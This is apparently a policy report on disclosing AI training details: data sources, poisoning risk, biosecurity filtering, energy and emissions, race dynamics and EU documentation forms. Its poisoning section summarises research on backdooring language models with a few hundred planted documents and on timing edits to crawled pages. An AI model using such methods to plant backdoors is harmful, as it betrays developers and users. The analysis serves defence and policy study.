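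Open Future and xAI also disagree about what detailed lists would contain. Open Future expects developers' lists of domains to be nearly identical, because every major developer collects whatever public data it can reach. xAI says its unusual sources give it an advantage. Open Future may be right about the open web, and xAI may be right about collections that a company buys or makes. Comparing domain lists from several leading developers would show whether their web sources are nearly identical.

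### Whether summaries change anything

Shen and colleagues identify two problems besides the specification gap. One is the enforcement gap, the difference between what a law requires and what anyone can check. A model can learn from a book without reproducing it, so failing to extract the book doesn't show that it was absent from the training data. Researchers can sometimes confirm that a developer used the data it listed, but to catch an omission they have to know what to look for. Judges also struggle to check disclosures. In a copyright case, Meta disclosed nine magazine issues over a 17-year period as training material, and the judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

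The other problem, the impact gap, is that publishing information may not change what developers do or what the public understands. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work that found most people can neither follow nor use the large volume of information that mandatory disclosure produces. A developer could therefore file an accurate summary every year without changing its practices.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) compares the existing statements to "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, and doubts that more detail of the same kind would help. A list of contents does not explain why a developer chose them or how anyone could contest the choice. For instance, outsiders do not know how the leading companies' crawlers decide which pages to collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked,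 English-language institutional sites.

Orr asks why a developer keeps one page and drops another, which is harder to answer safely than a request for sources. Giving those reasons comes close to publishing the filtering procedures, which a rival could copy. A developer could publish its aims, such as preferring textbooks to forum posts, and show the filtering rules themselves only to an auditor.

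Popular AI makes the more modest argument that summaries give people leads to follow. An illustrator may learn a dataset's name and the years in which the developer collected it. This is most useful if the dataset is public. LAION, a public collection of captioned image links, came with an index that lets anyone search for images matching a description, so an illustrator who sees its name in a summary can look for particular drawings. If the summary lists only "licensed data", the illustrator has nothing to search. Privacy regulators can use leads too, because when a company reports training on user data, the regulator knows which services to ask about.

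Meta's use of Books3, a collection of pirated books, to train the first Llama model came up in a copyright lawsuit. Hugging Face notes that Meta cut its description of the training data to a single paragraph for Llama 2. Naming Books3 evidently gave rights holders useful information and gave Meta a reason to name fewer datasets. When disclosure is voluntary, the most candid developer takes the greatest legal risk, which is a good argument for making every developer fill in the same form.

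### Data poisoning

Developers also give a security reason for keeping their sources secret. An attacker who knows where a developer collects text could plant material there to make the next model misbehave, an attack known as data poisoning.

Data poisoning is a real threat. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues calculated that they could have taken control of 0.01 per cent of a popular image dataset for $60 by buying expired web domains. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. About the same number worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model was trained on over 20 times as much text.

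An attacker who can succeed with only 250 documents hardly needs the developer's list, since anyone can guess that developers crawl the big public sites. The $60 attack was possible because the dataset listed exact web addresses whose contents other people would download later. The domain names on the European form are much less precise and describe a crawl that has already happened. They would help an attacker mainly if they exposed a poorly guarded site that the developer intended to crawl again. But they would also alert the site's owner, who could then watch for tampering.

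Filter rules and crawl schedules are more sensitive than sources. An attacker who knew the filter rules could write text that passed them. Carlini and colleagues also showed that an attacker who could predict when a Wikipedia page is copied for a snapshot could alter it just beforehand, leaving volunteers no time to correct it. Neither law makes developers publish their filter rules or future crawl schedules, so the risk of poisoning is a weak reason to object to the summaries.

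### When a developer has removed dangerous text

Some developers remove text about biological weapons before training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how well this works in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material about biological threats filtered out. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspect documents, then a small language model to choose which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation. The filtered models did little better than random guessing on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and performed normally on unrelated subjects.

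The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant to relearning it, whereas safeguards that developers add after pre-training had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. This makes filtering especially valuable for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or found with a search tool.

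An auditor who hears that a model knows little about biological weapons needs to know whether the developer filtered the training data, at which stages, and what happened when testers tried to undo the effect. Mid-training had a large effect on Olmo 3's mathematics, so a single unfiltered dataset at that stage might restore much of what an earlier filter had kept out.

Publishing the list of filter terms is far more hazardous than disclosing that the data was filtered. Each term may appear in public papers, but a list compiled by experts is an attention hazard because it shows which terms in all of biology are dangerous. Someone who had downloaded a filtered model could also use the list to find text for retraining it. The developer can instead publish the filter's general subject, the share of documents it removed and the test results. An auditor could check the list in confidence and submit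 known dangerous papers as membership queries to see whether the filter had removed them.

The European form has no obvious place to report filtering for biosecurity. It covers the removal of illegal content, but the virology papers a developer might filter out are usually legal. California's topic on data cleaning and its purpose seems to fit better, so a developer would probably have to disclose the filtering there, in general terms.

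### How coarse each answer can be

| User | Coarsest answer that would serve | Audience | Required now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Kinds of source and period of collection | Everyone | EU and California |
| Owner of a large website | Domain names, and how the crawler treats opt-outs | Everyone | EU |
| Author, artist or private person | Yes or no for one work or record | The person asking | No |
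| Privacy regulator | Services that supplied user data, and how the developer removed personal details | Categories for everyone; samples in confidence | Partly |
| Researcher checking a test score | Whether the exact questions appear in the data | Users of a search tool, or vetted researchers | No |
| Biosecurity auditor | Subject, stages and extent of filtering, with test results | Everyone; the terms in confidence | Partly, in California |

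Saying whether one novel was in the training data is far more specific than publishing the percentages in a data mixture, but it helps a rival less. A service that answered such queries would therefore help individual creators more than a longer summary would, and reveal less about how the model was trained. The main risk to the developer would be legal, because every yes could become evidence in a copyright case. Few companies are likely to offer such a service until a law requires it.

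## Energy use and emissions figures

Energy use is among the safest training details to publish because outsiders can't work out the data mixture or the reward rules from it. Two companies can train equally large models on completely different text and use the same amount of electricity. A training energy figure does give outsiders a rough estimate of total computation, and figures for everyday use can show how large a model is relative to others.

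### From chips to tonnes of carbon

A developer can read a training run's electricity use from meters or estimate it with an equation:

Energy = chip-hours × average power per chip × server overhead × building overhead

Server overhead covers the processors, memory and network equipment that work alongside the AI chips. Building overhead is mostly cooling. Engineers measure building overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a whole data centre uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the footprint of commercial models, assumes an American average of 1.45, while the most efficient large sites get close to 1.1. Developers also have to decide whether to count failed runs and the power chips draw while idle.

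Meta published energy data for Llama 4 in the model card, a short document that accompanies the weights. The copy in Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists 5 million chip-hours for Scout, one of the two models, at 700 watts per chip, which comes to 3,500 megawatt-hours (MWh). The 700 watts is the maximum rating of the H100 chips Meta used, although Meta describes the figure as adjusted for building overhead. Adding the average American overhead would bring the total to about 5,100 MWh, which still excludes electricity used by the rest of the servers. However, chips seldom draw their maximum power for a whole run.

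Developers calculate emissions by multiplying energy use by carbon intensity, the grams of carbon dioxide released for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. A location-based figure uses the average intensity of the local grid, while a market-based figure uses the intensity of the power the company has paid for, wherever it was generated. For training the two Llama 4 models, Meta reports 1,999 tonnes of location-based emissions and zero market-based emissions. Meta says it matches all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy, in a statement quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company documents. Companies usually match their use over a full year, so chips may run on gas power at night while the company counts solar power it bought elsewhere. People who live near a data centre learn more from the location-based figure.

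The emissions from an AI request depend heavily on where it is processed. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) estimates that, on the same hardware, one ordinary request to the open model Kimi K3 emits about 0.4 grams of carbon dioxide in Sweden, 2.5 in Germany and 3.2 in Texas. Berget sells computing in Sweden and benefits from the comparison, but it developed the method with outside researchers and published it.

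### What a competitor can calculate

AI21 Labs is one of the few companies that have published computation, energy and emissions figures for the same model. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) gives the company's figures for its language model Jurassic-2 as 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, 570,000 to 760,000 kWh and "2-300" tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so AI21 got between 2.2 and 2.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per joule.

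The same calculation works for other models whose chip-hours, active parameters and training tokens are public. The energy figures below for Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 assume 700 watts per chip and no overhead.

| Model | Chips | Computation (FLOP) | Energy (MWh) | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-2 | A100 and TPUv4 | 6.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 570–760 | 2.2–2.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Llama 4 Scout | H100 | 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3,500 | 3.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
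| Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,670 | 3.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,860 | 4.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> |

A competitor that knew only DeepSeek-V3's energy use and type of chip could use Scout's ratio to estimate the computation, but the estimate would be about a third too low. If the energy figure came from a meter for the whole building, uncertainty about overhead would widen the error to perhaps a factor of two. That is still much more precise than outsiders' estimates for GPT-6 Astra, where OpenAI's chip count leaves an 18-fold range. A developer with a good reason to hide its computation total would therefore also have to hide the energy used in the run. But a competitor would learn no more from the energy figure than from the total, and knowing the total would save it little work.

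A competitor can learn as much from emissions as from energy use if it knows the carbon intensity, which works out to 387 grams per kWh for both Llama 4 models. If Meta had published only Maverick's emissions of 645 tonnes, a competitor that assumed this intensity could have calculated the energy use, and from that the 2.38 million chip-hours. It could have learned nothing about the run from Meta's market-based emissions figure, which is zero.

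The Transparency Index's scorers took AI21's emissions range of 2 to 300 tonnes to mean 200 to 300 tonnes, since the literal range is too wide to be useful. AI21's electricity use supports their reading, because it would have produced about 220 to 290 tonnes at Llama 4's carbon intensity. If that reading is right, readers can infer nearly as much about the computation from the emissions as from the energy use.

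Wan and colleagues report that AI21 disclosed none of the three figures in 2025. A company that wants to keep its computation secret has reason to withhold all three, because readers could use any one to estimate the others, though AI21 may have had a different reason.

### Training and everyday use

Customers who want to reduce their own emissions need to know how much energy a model uses to answer them. Training happens once, but use continues for as long as people send requests. Mistral, a French developer, estimated that a 400-token response from its assistant emits 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. At that rate, the emissions from about 1.75 billion responses would equal the location-based emissions from training both Llama 4 models.

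Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company had published a comparison of its models' energy use. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, estimates the differences by testing open models on known hardware and matching each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it. It estimates that large models like Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol need on average almost four times as much energy as the same companies' small models, Haiku and Terra.

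Comparisons of models' energy use per token reveal more about their design than training energy figures do. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that a model's environmental impact per token is roughly proportional to its size. If Anthropic confirmed that Opus used four times as much energy per token as Haiku on the same chips, a competitor could guess that Opus had about four times as many active parameters. The guess would be rough, because energy per token also depends on how many users share a chip. Competitors can already make similar guesses from price and speed. A label that put models into broad efficiency bands would help customers choose while revealing less about design.

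### What companies have published

Wan and colleagues' 2025 Index found that ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main environmental figures, such as energy, water and carbon. Mistral's life-cycle study, published in July 2025, was the most thorough account from a large developer. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried it out with the French ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) says the study covered every phase, including hardware manufacture.

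Mistral's study of its model Mistral Large 2 gives totals of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water as of January 2025. These totals cover training and what Mistral calls 18 months of usage, although it had released the model only six months earlier. Mistral did not separate training from use or give the electricity in kilowatt-hours. If all the emissions had come from electricity, they would imply about 53,000 MWh at Llama 4's carbon intensity, or nearly 450,000 MWh on a grid 8.5 times cleaner. Competitors therefore can't calculate the amount of computation from these totals, but the public also can't tell how much training alone emitted. Mistral itself recommends requiring companies to publish the impact of training and of each use separately.

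OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed no greenhouse gas emissions by August 2026, when both were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026). California has since required a company-wide figure from companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue, under rules that WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) dates to 12 October. About 2,500 companies had until the second week of November to report their direct emissions and those from the power they buy. They include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026).

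California's emissions reporting requirement may miss much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's training, because both companies rent a great deal of computing. The usual accounting rules count the electricity used by servers rented in someone else's data centre as part of the renter's supply chain. Mirza (2026) explains in *What’s next for California’s climate laws following an appeals court split decision* that, just before the deadline, a federal appeals court let the required reports go ahead but stopped California from enforcing a further duty to report supply-chain emissions. The data centres' owners may have to report emissions from the rented servers, but in a total that covers all their customers.

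### Who needs the figures

Electricity planners need to know when a site will start drawing power, how much it will draw at its peak and how quickly its demand can change. They do not need the total energy used to train one model. Hourly readings of a site's power use, unlike an annual total, could show when a large training run began and ended, so a developer has some reason to give the hourly readings only to the grid operator.

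Local residents also need to know about data centre sites, such as how much water they use and whether they burn gas. *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to rely on gas for its new data centres but has said little about the effect on the climate. Ketan Joshi, a climate writer and critic of the industry, estimates in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* that the company's upcoming projects could emit nearly 20 million tonnes a year. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts all the computing Anthropic has committed to and estimates its emissions in 2028 at up to 32 million tonnes. Neither estimate required information about how Anthropic trained Claude.

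Site records could make such estimates much firmer. Joshi calculates that 1.7 gigawatts of generators that Anthropic agreed to buy in November would emit about 6 million tonnes a year. If they ran at full power all year, that figure would imply about 400 grams per kWh. At the 640 grams that the Sustainable AI Group assumes for gas generators at data centres, the total would be 9.5 million tonnes. A year of fuel records would show how much the generators actually emitted without revealing anything about a model.

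Climate researchers can also estimate national totals by adding up emissions from individual sites. The Associated Press's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution as Climate Talks Unveil* (2026) reports a Harvard estimate that the 400 largest American data centres emitted more greenhouse gas in one year than Denmark, before the AI boom had fully begun. But Eric Masanet, who studies data centres at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that outsiders can't always tell whether a site is running AI or streaming films, and that company reports don't list AI separately.

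Annual energy and emissions figures for AI, divided between research and serving users, would be more complete than figures for each finished model. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and research took about half of its computing in 2025. If both proportions held in the same year, figures for the final runs alone would leave out roughly 95 per cent of the electricity OpenAI used for computing. Annual totals also combine the final runs with many experiments, which would make it harder for a competitor to work out how much computation went into any one model.

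### European rules and the missing standard

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption" (*Annex XI*, 2024). A developer that doesn't know this figure may estimate it from the computation used. A competitor would reverse the conversion to estimate the computation from the energy figure.

The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's voluntary code of practice has a field for training energy in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures. The public doesn't see this figure, because developers give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities only on request, and those bodies must keep it confidential. A developer may write "N/A" if its chip or cloud supplier has not provided essential information, but it should then say what is missing.

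The form also treats energy as less sensitive than computation. National authorities receive energy use to two significant figures but computation only to its order of magnitude. For Llama 4 Scout, they would see 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and 3,500 MWh. If they guessed that Meta had used H100s, the ratios for Scout and DeepSeek-V3 would narrow the computation to between 4 and 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the drafters meant to keep the more exact total from national authorities, the energy field partly defeats that purpose.

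*AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) found that the EU AI Act's reporting rules left out the energy used to run models after training, and proposed an interpretation that would include it. On the EU's model documentation form, developers report how much computation a model needs for a sample task, but not how much electricity.

Companies can fairly object that there is no standard method for calculating these figures. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues found several standard approaches to parts of the problem but no comprehensive one. Depending only on the method, the emissions figure for Llama 4 can be zero tonnes, 2,000 tonnes or, with average building overhead added, 2,900 tonnes. Without a shared method, a company that counted all its emissions could look worse than one that left out half of them.

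In spring 2026 the European Commission consulted developers and suppliers on how to measure the energy used to train and run AI models, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The Commission hopes to produce a measurement framework and possibly a public label. The Act also calls for technical standards on energy-efficient development. The French telecoms regulator Arcep (2025) wants those standards to include a common framework for measuring environmental impact. The Commission has also drafted an efficiency rating for whole data centres, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils energy rating scheme for data centres amid rise in emissions* (2026).

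Until a standard exists, a developer can publish its electricity use and say what it counted. Meta's model card omits overhead, but it gives the chip-hours and the assumed power, so readers can add the overhead and apply a different carbon intensity. Without a standard, present figures are a poor basis for ranking companies, but they are still worth publishing.

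## Whether revealing the scale of training intensifies the race

A competitor that learns how much computation a model took may conclude that it is falling behind and respond by buying more chips or cutting its safety tests short, even though it still doesn't know how to build the model. This is the one serious hazard of publishing aggregate figures, and an example of what Bostrom calls a signalling hazard. Researchers who have modelled technology races disagree about when the hazard outweighs the benefits of openness.

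### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety of 0.7, the AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

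A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so with an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, the maximum capability is 2, and their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half its capability. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and the weaker one 0.6. The stronger team wins, with a 25 per cent chance of disaster.

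If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that its lead is 0.3, and it can set its safety level no higher than 0.3 without risking defeat. If it chose 0.5, the weaker team could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.2, and would prefer that risk to losing. At a safety level of 0.3, the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent.

Now suppose the weaker team's capability is only 0.4. With public information, the stronger team sees that it is 1.1 ahead and takes every precaution, so there is no risk. With private information it doesn't know how far ahead it is, and the risk is still 25 per cent.

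Publicity therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. The table gives the average risk over all possible capabilities, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. The right-hand column is for less hostile teams in a race where capability matters less than cutting corners.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
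|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, but developers can no longer choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams in 2013 knew almost nothing about their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers can compare their models on public tests, so their realistic choice is between the last two rows. Which of those is safer depends on the race.

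A FLOP total also reveals only part of a team's capability, which in the model includes its methods, data and staff. Publishing the total would move rivals only part of the way from the second row to the third.

### How much a small lead matters

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They modelled two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, with this equation:

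Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead in score))

A state that leads by 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 5 and 88 per cent of the time when it is 20. Cutting corners therefore gains a state more in a more decisive race, and the risk of disaster is usually higher.

Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness was above about 6. Below that level, states that know they are evenly matched have little to gain from cutting corners on safety, and both become more careful. When capabilities are private, a weak state still takes safety risks because it assumes its rival is probably ahead.

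Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be decisive in their final stages, or when a technology improves on an existing one, and less decisive in new fields. AI development has features of both. Scaling up a known method brings fairly predictable gains, but Mertens and colleagues found that computation explained only about a third of the differences in performance between AI models, so a lead in computation alone is far from decisive. Both race models also assume a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another. The race models fit better if some future system would give its owner a permanent advantage.

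### How competitors have responded to news of progress

GPT-3 is the clearest case of a published model changing competitors' plans. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something similar in 2020. They seem not to have built one because they didn't realise how useful it would be, or how predictably models improved with size. DeepMind trained Gopher within months of the GPT-3 paper, using almost twice as much computation as GPT-3.

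This shows that news about scale can redirect a competitor's spending. But OpenAI had published GPT-3's size together with test results for it and seven smaller models, so readers could see how much the extra computation had improved performance. The total computation alone would have shown only that OpenAI was willing to pay for a large run. Every major developer now knows that scale helps, so publishing another large total could not have the same effect.

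Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch might affect "acceleration risk", the danger of speeding up the race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less than GPT-3 would reduce this risk. The forecasts concerned the timing and publicity of the launch, not the effect of publishing how much computation was used in training.

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) notes a more recent case from mathematics, in which OpenAI began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding also considers Anthropic's April 2026 warning about the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos Preview model, but could not tell from public records whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule. In Ding's own model, news of a competitor's progress encourages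 pursuit if the lead still looks catchable and discourages it otherwise.

Evidence that competitors cut safety in response is weaker still. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but added to their risk of a setback. The 338 participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent did. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

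Both results came from exploratory analysis, after the data did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. The researchers varied the size of the risk but not what players knew about each other, so the experiment can't show whether secrecy would have made players more careful.

### What a total adds to a public building programme

AI companies already advertise their scale. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an autumn 2025 article in Transformer, reports that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres that year, that Google's parent company raised its capital spending plans to $85 billion, and that OpenAI had signed deals that could cost it more than $1 trillion.

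Announcements of a company's future computing power matter more to a competitor planning its own spending than the FLOP total of a finished training run. Data centres take a long time to build, so a competitor that waited for the total before ordering one would be late.

The total computation used in training shows how much of its computing power a company devoted to one model. OpenAI's chip count for GPT-6 Astra narrowed the model's training computation only to an 18-fold range, so the true figure could be up to about four times higher or lower than the middle of that range. The exact figure might alarm or reassure a competitor that had assumed the middle.

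Publishing the total compute used to train GPT-5 could have reassured competitors. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and continuing that trend would have required 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of pre-training for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had published the figure, competitors that expected the trend to continue would have learned that their estimates were too high. But they might also have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had lost faith in scaling. According to Transformer, OpenAI was short of chips and had found ways to improve its models with less compute. A small total for a very capable model could even be more alarming than a large one, because it would suggest that the developer had found a much better method.

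A company that already buys every chip it can get and afford can hardly buy faster when a rival reports a large FLOP total, though it could still shorten its safety tests. The report is more likely to affect spending by companies or governments that have not yet decided whether to compete. A FLOP total probably adds little to the pressure that companies already create by announcing new data centres and releasing better models.

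### The missile gap

Secrecy can intensify a race too, if each side overestimates the other. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to close this supposed "missile gap". In 1961, when it had 40 such missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four.

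Khrushchev had hoped to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the buildup might not have happened if he had been able to back up his claims. They also cite Albert Einstein, who later said he would not have supported work on the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

However, the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, four years after it learned the truth. Correcting the mistake did not end the race, perhaps because the missile programme had gained other purposes and supporters by then. If AI companies have already committed money to data centres, accurate training totals may also come too late to change their plans.

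Emery-Xu and colleagues also give examples in which openness made things worse or secrecy helped. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, publicly demonstrated Soviet ability and led President Eisenhower to speed up an American programme he had treated as a low priority. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since the researchers chose them to fit its categories.

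The missile gap is best seen as a warning about claims that nobody can check. An AI company's announcement of a giant cluster is more like Khrushchev's boast than an audited FLOP total is. If competitors will react to one another's scale anyway, it is safer for them to react to accurate figures.

### Agreements to slow down

Rivals that want to slow down together need to know whether the others are doing so. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances more slowly. Both risk a disaster whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. They can agree to keep pace with that research, each threatening to speed up if the other does.

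The agreement to develop safely is harder to keep if a company can hide its progress until it releases a product. If safe development is half as fast as the maximum speed, a company that cheats and hides its work for six months could gain a lead of three months of full-speed development before its rival noticed. When the risk of disaster is low, the companies race no matter how quickly they would detect cheating. When the risk is high enough, they can cooperate even if detection takes a long time. At risk levels in between, cooperation lasts only if they would detect cheating quickly.

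*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found, in an earlier model, that faster detection could also undermine cooperation. Each company can stop developing for good but doesn't know whether its rival would ever stop. When a company can quickly detect that its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting for proof before stopping too, but if both wait, neither stops.

In one numerical example, each company thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If the model's time is counted in years, both might still stop together when news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. If it takes less than about seven months, one company could stop first and expect a willing rival to follow. At delays between those two, both companies always keep racing. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore make a stop less likely when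 trust is low.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the boldest proposal for sharing facts between rivals. Its Plan A is an agreement between the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that under this plan everyone could see almost anything an AI researcher could see, including training code, architecture designs and scaling curves, and could run any experiment a researcher could run. The main exceptions are customers' data and model weights, which would be hidden even from the researchers.

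Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, likes the idea because outsiders would not have to guess in advance which facts were relevant. Researchers at competing companies, who know best what to look for, could also spot dangerous practices and object to them at once. But Cotra acknowledges that the plan would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system based on independent auditors instead.

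Total transparency would mean publishing training recipes as well as totals, so its safety depends on the agreement that accompanies it. Sharing a recipe is much less dangerous if rivals have promised to develop AI slowly and can catch anyone who doesn't. Without such an agreement, it would help every well-funded developer move faster, so the proposal is a poor argument for one company to publish its methods alone. If an agreement limited only the size of training runs, the parties could share verified totals and keep their recipes secret.

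### What would settle the question, and whether to round or delay

Companies' internal budgets would be the best evidence because they would show whether managers ordered more chips or shortened safety tests after learning a competitor's total training computation. Outsiders could get weaker evidence by comparing published totals with Epoch AI's earlier estimates. If publishing totals intensifies the race, competitors should spend more when a total is higher than expected than when it is lower. Researchers would need totals that were published separately from the models, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether competitors had reacted to the computation or to the test scores. They could also repeat Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment with some players unable to see their opponent's position.

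Rounding would do little to hide how far ahead a developer is. A company that used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP learns that it is far behind whether its competitor reports 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> or "about 10<sup>26</sup>". Rounding is more useful for preventing competitors from combining totals to work out a model's size or the developer's utilisation. A broad category, such as "more than 10<sup>25</sup>", would hide more of the difference in scale, but competitors could still estimate it from chip counts.

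Delaying publication of a training run's scale would weaken the signal to competitors. If the largest runs grew fivefold each year, a figure published a year late would be about a fifth of the current scale, though competitors could allow for that growth. But the same delay would make the figure nearly useless for checking compliance with an agreement to slow down.

Developers could avoid this conflict by giving exact totals promptly to a trusted monitor and publishing them later. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) suggests that mandatory disclosure would be valuable even if only government officials received the information. If companies agreed to limit training runs, the monitor would also have to tell each one promptly whether the others had stayed within the limit, which it could do without revealing anyone's total.

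## What regulators and auditors need

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can already receive exact training totals in confidence and ask developers for a technical file on each general-purpose model. California and New York require developers to publish more about safety but almost nothing about training. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, mostly need facts that are in neither the European file nor the American reports.

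### The European file

Under European law, a developer's duties depend partly on how much computation was used to train its model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risks if it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train.

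A developer has to estimate a model's total training compute before the main run begins. If it expects to pass 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. The regulator needs nothing else for this duty. Developers file the notice through a confidential platform, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

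The Commission receives parts of the training recipe only if a developer asks for an exception, which it can do by arguing that its model passed the threshold but is not among the most advanced. The developer should then supply actual or forecast test scores, and the Commission strongly advises it to add the architecture, parameter count, data processing and training techniques.

The technical file is a separate duty, and Annex XI of the AI Act lists what it must contain. The *Model Documentation Form* in the voluntary code of practice turns that list into fields, with different versions for different readers.

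| Detail | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description, about 20 words | Same | Same |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Kinds and origins of data; how the developer processed them | General description | Same | Same |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
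| Computation | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Length of training | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | Range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Energy | Two significant figures | Same | Nothing |
| Training stages, and reasons for the main choices | General description, about 600 words | Same | Nothing |

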